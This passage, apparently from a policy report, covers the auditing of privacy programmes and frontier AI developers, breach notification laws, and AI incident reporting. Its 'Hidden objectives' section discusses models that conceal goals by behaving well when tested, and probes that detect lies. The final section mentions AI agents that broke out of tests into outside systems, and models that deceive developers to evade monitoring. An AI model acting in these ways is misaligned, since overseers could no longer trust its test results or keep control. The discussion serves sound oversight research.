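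A former employee later said that in 2011 and 2012 he had tried and failed to persuade senior executives to use Facebook's contractual right to audit outside developers. An assessor who started from the ways users' data could leak, rather than from management's list, would probably have asked how often the company used that right.

### Stricter instructions

The FTC rewrote the assessor's instructions in its 2019 settlement with Facebook. The company still selects the assessor, but both the FTC and the board's privacy committee must approve the choice, and the company cannot remove the assessor without the committee's vote. The assessor must look for gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence examined, and explain why it is enough to support each finding. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. The assessor must give the FTC its documents within ten days of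 a request and cannot withhold them as trade secrets or legally privileged material.

The new instructions seem to have worked better. In 2023 the FTC reported that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. FTC staff thought that their number and the severity of the worst ones presented "substantial risks to the public". Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023) reported that the agency proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until an assessor had confirmed that the programme was sound. That would have given an auditor something close to a veto over releases. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) noted that the FTC had redacted so much of its public filing that it was not clear what the weaknesses were. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether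 they justified the proposal.

The company still pays the assessor, so an assessor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Gray suggested that the FTC hire and direct assessors itself and bill the company. The FTC had already taken some control over assessors in other cases. Its order against the nutrition company Herbalife let the agency object to the auditor's work plan and budget, and dismiss the auditor. In 2017 it accused the rewards company Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow, and then required Upromise to get the agency's approval for the scope and design of assessments in advance.

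### Certification and cybersecurity audits

The GDPR provides for outside checks through certification. Under Articles 42 and 43, an accredited body can certify that a company's data processing meets criteria approved by a data protection authority or, for an EU-wide seal, by the European Data Protection Board. A certificate lasts up to three years. Authorities can still take enforcement action against a certified company, but they can take the certificate into account when setting a fine.

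Few companies have used GDPR certification. Luxembourg launched the first national scheme only in 2022, and the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, won approval that October, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. Certification is voluntary and costs money, and the legal benefit is small. The slow start is a warning for AI law. Still, Luxembourg's scheme shows that attestation can be useful if the criteria are good. It uses an international attestation standard much like the one that Google's and Facebook's assessors followed, but the country's data protection authority wrote the criteria. Gray similarly noted that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit.

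Under rules in force since 1 January 2026, California's privacy agency requires yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, and from larger firms that handle the data of many Californians. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit by 1 April 2028. Those with revenue of $50 million to $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones have until April 2030.

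The auditor may be an employee but must then report to an executive who does not run cybersecurity. The rules list the safeguards to examine, such as encryption and access controls, and repeat the FTC's ban on relying primarily on management's assertions. Each year, an executive certifies to the agency that the business completed an audit, but the agency does not automatically receive the audit itself.

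### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The requirement closely follows the audit clause in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year, because the Illinois statute, unlike the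 Facebook order, gives nobody outside management a say in hiring or dismissing the auditor.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit report must cover two main subjects, compliance and internal controls. It must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power.

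The state laws don't require developers to appoint a responsible officer, but the audit question about senior staff partly makes up for this. If a developer had put nobody in charge, the auditor would have to state that in a signed report. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by naming a chief AI safety officer or giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor would not have to check whether the developer had reported an incident on time.

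More seriously, Illinois does not forbid the auditor to rely mainly on what managers say. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Google and Facebook orders also required generally accepted procedures, and auditors satisfied them by attesting against criteria that management had set. The Illinois auditor must at least describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. A reader could see from this that the evidence consisted of interviews and policy documents, but an auditor who reviewed nothing else would not have broken the law.

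| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Standard the auditor applies | Reliance on management's statements | Who receives the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Facebook orders, 2011–12 | The company, with FTC approval | In practice, the company's own | Allowed | The FTC, sometimes only on request; the public saw redacted versions |
| Facebook order, 2019 | The company, with approval from the FTC and a board committee | The programme set out in the order | Not as the main evidence | The FTC |
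| California cybersecurity audits | The company, which may use its own staff | Safeguards listed in the rules | Not as the main evidence | The company; the privacy agency gets a certificate of completion |
| Illinois frontier audits | The company | The statute and the company's framework | No specific rule | The company; regulators and the public get redacted versions |

### Finding and approving the auditors

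Few organisations could audit AI safety well. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no audit experience or may lack the independence that Illinois requires. The EU's code of practice allows for this shortage. Its signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risk, but a company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Levi and colleagues advise developers in Illinois to consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would also give auditors some practice.

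California is trying to build up the AI auditing profession but does not yet require anyone to hire an auditor. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their technical expertise, explain the tests they propose to use and disclose possible conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organizations that misreport their findings or lose their independence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first such framework in the nation.

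The other law requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. CIO Dive reports that the registry includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". Its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality, so a registry would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could build the same kind of confidence in AI.

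Bennett's objection is reasonable, because registration makes an auditor look official even if its audits are poor. But standards for a new kind of audit rarely exist before someone has to do one. California's timetable partly addresses her objection, because the agency must publish its criteria for verifiers a year before the registry is due. Illinois's timetable is worse, because its audit requirement takes effect the day California's criteria are due, and developers there may have to choose their first auditors before any state has published criteria for them.

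SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, but it gives them a mostly legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Dropping that defence was wise, given the FTC's experience. When the FTC accused the identity-protection company LifeLock of poor data security in 2015, one commissioner dissented, citing an outside assessor's approval of the company's practices. Companies with something to hide benefit most from a certificate that protects them in court, so they have a strong incentive to look for a lenient auditor.

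The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than California by requiring "very large" developers to be assessed by licensed third parties. The government could then remove a bad assessor from the market directly by revoking its licence. However, the requirement would cover fewer developers than Illinois's audits, which start at a tenth of the federal revenue threshold.

### Compliance, adequacy and safety

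People who read that a developer has passed an audit may assume that its models are safe. An auditor could mean something much narrower.

In the earlier example, a company promises that copying a model's weights requires two people's approval. An auditor could draw a random sample of transfers from the logs and look for the second approval. If 1% of transfers lack it, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Such a sample is good evidence of how the company usually behaves, but it could easily miss a theft, which takes only one transfer. If only one transfer in 100,000 lacked the second approval, the same sample would catch it about 0.3% of the time. An auditor concerned with catastrophe should therefore have software check every transfer, and also try to copy a file with only one approval to see whether the system stops it.

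A developer can follow its framework even if the framework is inadequate. For example, a rule requiring two approvals will not stop two corrupt employees, or a hacker who controls both their accounts. To judge whether the rule is strict enough, an auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and the state laws offer few. Many frameworks require little, as Stelling and colleagues' low scores showed. A developer could comply fully with a weak framework and receive a clean report in Illinois.

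Faithfully following a good framework does not prove that a model is safe. The prescribed tests could miss a dangerous capability, or the safeguards could fail against an unforeseen attack. Illinois does not ask its auditors for an opinion on whether a model is safe, which is probably realistic. But readers may infer one anyway, as policymakers did with the FTC's assessments.

### Four levels of assurance

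*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit assesses adequacy as well as compliance, and it covers the whole company because a model can cause harm through internal use or theft without reaching a customer.

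Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

- At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors lean heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company.
- AAL-3 demands still more evidence and takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
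- At AAL-4 auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

Brundage and colleagues think that every frontier developer should start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, no audit can rule out serious deception by a determined developer. PwC's 2017 opinion on Facebook would have ranked near the bottom of this scale, and readers would have learned more from that rating than from the phrase "reasonable assurance".

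Brundage and colleagues argue that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as governance, every year and reassess after a new release or a serious incident, while software would monitor the rest continuously. Illinois requires only the yearly review. A developer could receive its report in March and release a much more capable model in April, and an auditor might not examine that model until the following year.

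To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Gray's study shows why this could help. In 2011 the board reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had examined, including too much reliance on what managers said, but nobody inspected PwC's privacy work in this way.

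Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason to read the paper's optimistic claims about the market with some care. But the paper also states that its two highest levels are out of reach, which goes against those organisations' interest.

### How much access an auditor needs

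Auditors want deep access to a model so that they don't miss problems, but developers worry that an auditor with such access could leak trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access helps. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, each of which received some information about a model and used it to answer an audit question. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internal activity, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

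Each combination of access, data and computing power was assigned the best score that any probe design achieved with it. Combinations with the same score form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve connects "deep access, few queries" with "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries without worsening the score. If more of a resource never improves the score, auditors have no reason to demand more of it.

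The importance of access to a model's internals depended on the task. In one task, which used 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped most, and access mattered less. Access was decisive in another task, where the probe had to detect whether a developer was cheating by reporting the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had chosen.

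The remaining task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of the model's internal activity was crucial, but access to more layers added little. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe still did.

Regulators could use this trade-off to bargain with a developer that refuses to reveal everything, accepting access to one layer of internal activity along with many queries. But Goyal and colleagues knew which answers were lies and could train their probes on labelled examples, which an auditor would not have for a new model. Their tasks also did not include the catastrophic risks in the state laws, so the trade-off they found may not apply to a test for help with biological weapons.

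In practice, auditors can have much less access than in these experiments. For the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. The investigation also used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Free credits probably do not count as a financial interest under the Illinois law, since they only cover the cost of testing. Still, an auditor that cannot afford its own tests depends on the developer's goodwill. A law could address this by requiring developers to supply a set amount of computing power, as Illinois requires them to supply documents.

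Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few evaluators who work inside companies with deep access and more outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Amodei proposes both auditing and placing evaluators inside companies. The combination seems sensible, because an embedded evaluator could notice things that an auditor who visits once a year would not, while the auditor has less reason to sympathise with the company's staff.

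### Hidden objectives

Auditors who only observe a model's behaviour may be unable to verify some claims about it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective by behaving well whenever it recognises a test produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

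Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If the tests expose half of all models with hidden objectives, a pass lowers the chance to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If such models always conceal their objectives during testing, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests the auditor runs. The auditor usually does not know which case applies.

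Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from test result to conclusion. A fragile claim can still be true. They accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims, for example that a model has a certain capability or treats groups of people equally. To establish the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they want auditors to look inside the model too. They propose a pilot with three kinds of evidence:

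- a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for a given safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce that behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the behaviour came from that training.

The evidence that audits can work is promising but limited. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive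 ones. Such a probe would catch about 97 of these and also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections. One is that aviation and medicine manage with good testing and a documented safety argument. They reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, and engineers understand those failures fairly well, but nobody can yet identify such limits for a frontier model. Another objection is that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to put into law. They agree, so they make their pilot voluntary.

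Their most serious concern is that their remedy would reproduce the problem it is meant to solve. A probe can give consistent results without measuring what its designers think it measures, and developers could train models to satisfy it. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but does not rule it out. Parts of the pilot are also impractical for the largest models. They report that secure hardware can handle the probes and smaller experiments for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but cannot yet handle the full procedure for models above 405 billion.

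Other researchers prefer to assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design controls that limit the damage it can do. Seth and Sankarapu regard this approach as complementary. For now, it may be the more practical approach for an auditor, because an outsider can test whether a company monitors its model's actions and can shut the model down.

The paper somewhat overstates what the law demands. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, so an auditor can honestly certify compliance without knowing whether the model has any. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the difference between satisfying a statute and verifying the claim behind it. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies they surveyed against the original text, though SB 53 was one of the four. Their most useful recommendation, which would take little effort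 to adopt, is that legal texts should state which claims a behavioural test can support, so that nobody takes a pass as proof of anything more.

### What the regulator and the public can read

Auditors' reports on frontier models will contain information that should stay secret, such as weaknesses in the protection of model weights. The Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

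The developer makes these redactions and sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Under the engrossed bill, even a regulator that asks for the report gets it with redactions. This is weaker than the FTC's arrangement with Facebook, under which the FTC receives the whole assessment and can demand its supporting documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted versions while giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

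Gray thought that publication would also discipline auditors, who would be less willing to accept management's word if their peers could see them doing it. That argument applies to the description of methods, which an auditor can usually publish without helping an attacker. Findings about security could help an attacker, so they are better sent to the state. The Illinois bill exempts unredacted audit reports held by the two regulators from public records requests, but it gives the regulators no clear right to obtain them.

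## Breach notification in privacy law and what it has achieved

An audit describes a company's safeguards in a given year, but someone may still break through them soon afterwards. Breach notification laws require the company to report such breaches. Researchers have been testing the effects of these laws since the 2000s and have mostly found modest benefits, which depend heavily on whom the company has to notify.

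### How the GDPR's rules work

In December 2018, criminals telephoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked them into revealing their logins for Booking.com. The criminals could then see the bookings of more than 4,000 customers and the card details of nearly 300. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting the breach 22 days late.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. According to guidance from the European authorities, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It can take a short time to investigate a possible breach, but it cannot postpone the deadline by failing to investigate. The Dutch authority decided that Booking.com was aware of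 a breach on 13 January 2019, so its report was due on 16 January, but the company sent it on 7 February.

The law defines a breach broadly, as losing, destroying or altering personal data as well as exposing it. A hospital therefore has a breach if ransomware locks its patient records or a nurse emails a patient's file to the wrong person. The controller must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, so it usually wouldn't have to report losing a laptop if the data was strongly encrypted and backed up.

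The first report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the controller's response. Few controllers know all this after three days, so the GDPR lets them add details in stages. A controller that misses the deadline has to explain why.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected, in plain language and without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to do this if encryption made the data unreadable or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The authority can overrule a controller that decides not to tell people.

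The controller must also keep a log of every breach, including those it did not report, that records the facts, the effects and the remedy. The authority can use the log to check whether the controller was right not to report a breach. In 2020 the Irish authority fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly.

### The American state laws

Gold explains that American state breach notification laws generally apply when someone acquires certain kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers, account credentials or health records, without permission. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that at least 25 states required notice whenever an outsider had probably obtained such data. Others required it only if harm to consumers was also likely.

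A harm test can leave serious breaches unreported. In July 2024 AT&T announced that hackers had taken the call records of nearly all its mobile customers. Such records can reveal an affair or a call to a clinic. In *Data Breach Reporting Requirements Must Change In AI Age*, Walke (2024) thought a company could argue either way about whether the federal harm test for telephone companies required notice in such a case. He thought Oklahoma's narrower law probably did not require it. He wants companies to notify customers every time hackers take their data, which would remove the guesswork but lead to many more letters about trivial breaches.

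The state where the customer lives determines which law applies. The data broker ChoicePoint had sold personal records to fraudsters, and in February 2005 it first wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, because no other state had a notification law. After a public outcry, it wrote to about 110,000 people elsewhere. Eight more states had laws in effect by the end of that year, and 19 followed in 2006.

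Many states require notice "without unreasonable delay", while others set a deadline in days. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days. Police can often ask a company to wait if a notice would interfere with an investigation.

Most states also somewhat relax their notice requirements for companies with their own written policies, as in the Virginia rule that the Kennedy School Review article quotes. A bank that had planned to alert customers through its app, for example, would not have to redesign its notice during a crisis. But a company could write procedures that give customers very little information.

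### The effect on identity theft

Legislators expected breach notification to reduce harm by prompting victims to protect themselves, pushing companies to invest in security to avoid bad publicity, and showing regulators which safeguards fail.

Romanosky and colleagues found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used identity theft complaints that victims filed with the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year into 800 observations. Breach counts could not show whether the laws worked, since the laws revealed breaches that companies would otherwise have kept quiet. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in complaints after a state's law took effect with the change in states without one. They adjusted for permanent differences between states, national trends, income,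 unemployment, other fraud complaints, and laws that let people freeze their credit files.

The researchers found no sign that states had passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there, which would have made the comparison misleading. States with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner or faster. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and an unrelated concern with digital signatures.

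The estimate changed between versions of the study. HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes an early draft that found no statistically significant effect. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that data up to 2007 showed an average reduction of only 2%. The larger estimate came after the researchers added data from two more years, during which more states adopted laws.

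The 6.1% is also hard to interpret. Many victims never find out how a thief got their data, so the researchers had to analyse all identity theft complaints together. The highest estimate the paper cites is that breaches caused 35% of identity theft. Even at that share, if the 6.1% is a drop in all complaints, identity theft from breaches must have fallen by about 17% (6.1/35), which would be a surprisingly large effect.

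Other weaknesses could have hidden some of the benefit. A notice may prompt a victim to complain to the FTC, which makes the law look less effective. A national company that improves its security because of one state's law also protects customers in the states used for comparison.

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* uses a newer method to study FTC complaints from 2000 onwards. It compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted average of other states whose complaints had followed a similar path before the law. The basic duty to tell consumers had only a small effect. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced complaints by about 10%, while laws that required companies to tell people about even low-risk breaches increased them by about 4%.

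Kesari's results suggest that the laws differ widely in their effects, which an average across all of them, like the 6.1%, does not show. These results are not conclusive either. States that require notice to a regulator may also have more active attorneys general, whose work could account for some of the 10%. The 4% increase could have occurred because people stopped paying attention to notices, or just because more notices led more people to look for fraud and report it.

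### Do people act on a notice?

Most people seem to do little after a breach, at least when protecting themselves takes effort. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Apu Kapadia, 2020) examined browsing and password data from 249 volunteers. Of the 63 who had accounts on websites that announced breaches, a third changed their passwords there, and only 13% did so within three months. The sample is small, but the data record people's behavior directly, which surveys cannot do.

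People respond to breach notices more often when the company handles most of the steps. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, a 2016 RAND survey, found that 62% of those who recalled a recent notice said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. But monitoring mostly alerts people to fraud after it has started, while a credit freeze can prevent a thief from opening an account.

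One explanation for inaction is notice fatigue. The law professor Fred Cate warned in 2005 that people who received too many notices would stop paying attention, and Kesari's 4% figure is consistent with that. A notice can still be worth sending if it cheaply helps even a minority of victims, so Cate went too far when he later argued that notices are inadequate if breaches do real harm and a waste of money if they do not.

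There is less direct evidence that people ignore notices because they receive so many. They may just not understand them. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Yixin Zou and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices and found that most required advanced reading skills and many played down the risk. Making notices clearer might help more than sending fewer of them.

### Publicity as an incentive

According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), breach notification laws are supposed to improve security mainly through the threat to a company's reputation and sales, and secondarily through the threat of lawsuits. The paper describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled".

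Investors react to breaches, but usually not by much. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, though the effect was short-lived. Another study from that year found that, over four quarters, breached companies performed worse overall than similar companies, but their sales grew more. Customers do not seem to leave in large numbers either. In the RAND survey, only 11% of people who recalled a notice said they had stopped dealing with the company.

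Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that when attackers took consumers' financial information, shareholders lost far more than the company's direct costs. These companies responded by strengthening their risk management. This is some of the better evidence that publicity changes behaviour, but the companies studied had already been attacked, and notification laws are also supposed to influence companies that have not.

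The more harm a company expects from disclosing a breach, the more reason it has to hide it. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) tested this in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?* by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would explain part of the gap.

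In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, even though the FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber later paid the states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC's investigation. Nobody knows how many other companies have concealed breaches without being caught.

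### What regulators learn

Regulators in Europe receive many breach reports, but the totals partly reflect how willing controllers are to report. The law firm DLA Piper's latest survey found an average of 443 reports a day. In its survey a year before, the Netherlands had about 33,500 reports and Germany about 27,800, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why the Dutch rate per person was more than five times the German rate. More likely, German controllers report too little, Dutch controllers report too much, or both.

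Most breach reports lead to no further action. The UK's ICO received about 14,000 in the first year of the GDPR, up from about 3,300 the year before, according to its report *GDPR: One Year On* (2019). Only about 17.5% of the cases it closed required the organisation to do anything more, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine.

Those minor reports can still be useful in bulk. In the ICO's published figures, ordinary mistakes, such as emailing data to the wrong person, have regularly caused more reported breaches than cyberattacks. A regulator that heard only about the worst breaches might write guidance only about hacking. But there is little direct evidence on how often regulators use such statistics to prevent later breaches. Kesari's 10% figure is the most encouraging sign that telling a regulator helps, though the benefit could come from companies' fear of an investigation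 rather than from what the regulator learned.

### Where to set the threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority of a breach to 96 hours and raising the threshold for notification, which would mean fewer reports to regulators. Controllers must currently report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal they would report only one that is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025).

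According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council, which represents the member states, kept both changes in the negotiating position it adopted on 21 October 2026. It wants controllers to report through national portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Until a final text takes effect, the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold still apply.

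The longer deadline is the less important change. White & Case (2026) expects it to make very little difference to most companies, because first reports will still be brief and details will still follow later.

The higher threshold matters much more. The EU's data protection board and its supervisor for EU institutions support it because they think it would greatly reduce paperwork without weakening the protection of individuals (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Their support carries some weight because the board represents the authorities that would receive fewer reports. The law firm King & Spalding warns that authorities would lose information about weaknesses across whole industries, although it accepts that the current volume of reports can be overwhelming.

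The change would also give controllers a stronger reason to understate the risk of a breach. Mondaq notes that "high risk" is already the test for telling the people affected. At present, a controller that rates a breach as medium risk must still report it to the authority, which can disagree and order the controller to tell those people. Under the proposal, a controller that gave the same rating would not have to tell either the authority or the people affected. It would still have to record the breach in its log, but the authority would see the record only if it knew to ask for it.

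A lower notification threshold therefore gives regulators more data but also more work. Kesari's results favour a low threshold for notifying regulators and a higher one for notifying the public, who should hear mainly about breaches that call for action. The GDPR already requires roughly this.

American health privacy law offers a less burdensome way to collect reports of minor breaches. A hospital must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the federal government within 60 days of discovering it. It can log smaller breaches and report them up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year, although it must still tell the affected patients within 60 days of discovery. Officials get the data without having to open a file on each minor breach. However, the government may not learn of a small breach for more than a year, even if it exposed very sensitive records. The hospital also does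 not have to report an incident of any size if its own risk assessment finds a low probability that the information was compromised.

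## Reporting AI safety incidents to governments

A hospital may have to report the loss of an unencrypted laptop even if nobody ever misuses the patient records on it. Frontier AI developers must also report certain incidents, but American state laws mostly require this only after someone has died or been injured. During 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into the systems of several outside organisations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted that none of these incidents clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

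### What developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
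- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone comes to harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would usually have nothing to report until someone used them to hurt people. If it instead copied the Social Security numbers of the developer's staff, many US states would require the developer to notify the staff even if no fraud followed.

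The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, so the threshold is lower than the American one for catastrophic harm, but the definition still depends on the event's outcome.

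| Law | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Required content | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (in effect) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
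| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in effect) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and an analysis of the cause | AI Office |

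The code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company that has signed it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The shortest deadlines are for events that may still be spreading, which makes sense if quick reports are meant to let governments act.

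California gives developers more time to report but requires much less of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that a developer doesn't have to correct or expand its report after submitting a "short and plain" description. SB 53 also does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. A first breach report under the GDPR can be just as brief, but the controller has to supply the missing details later.

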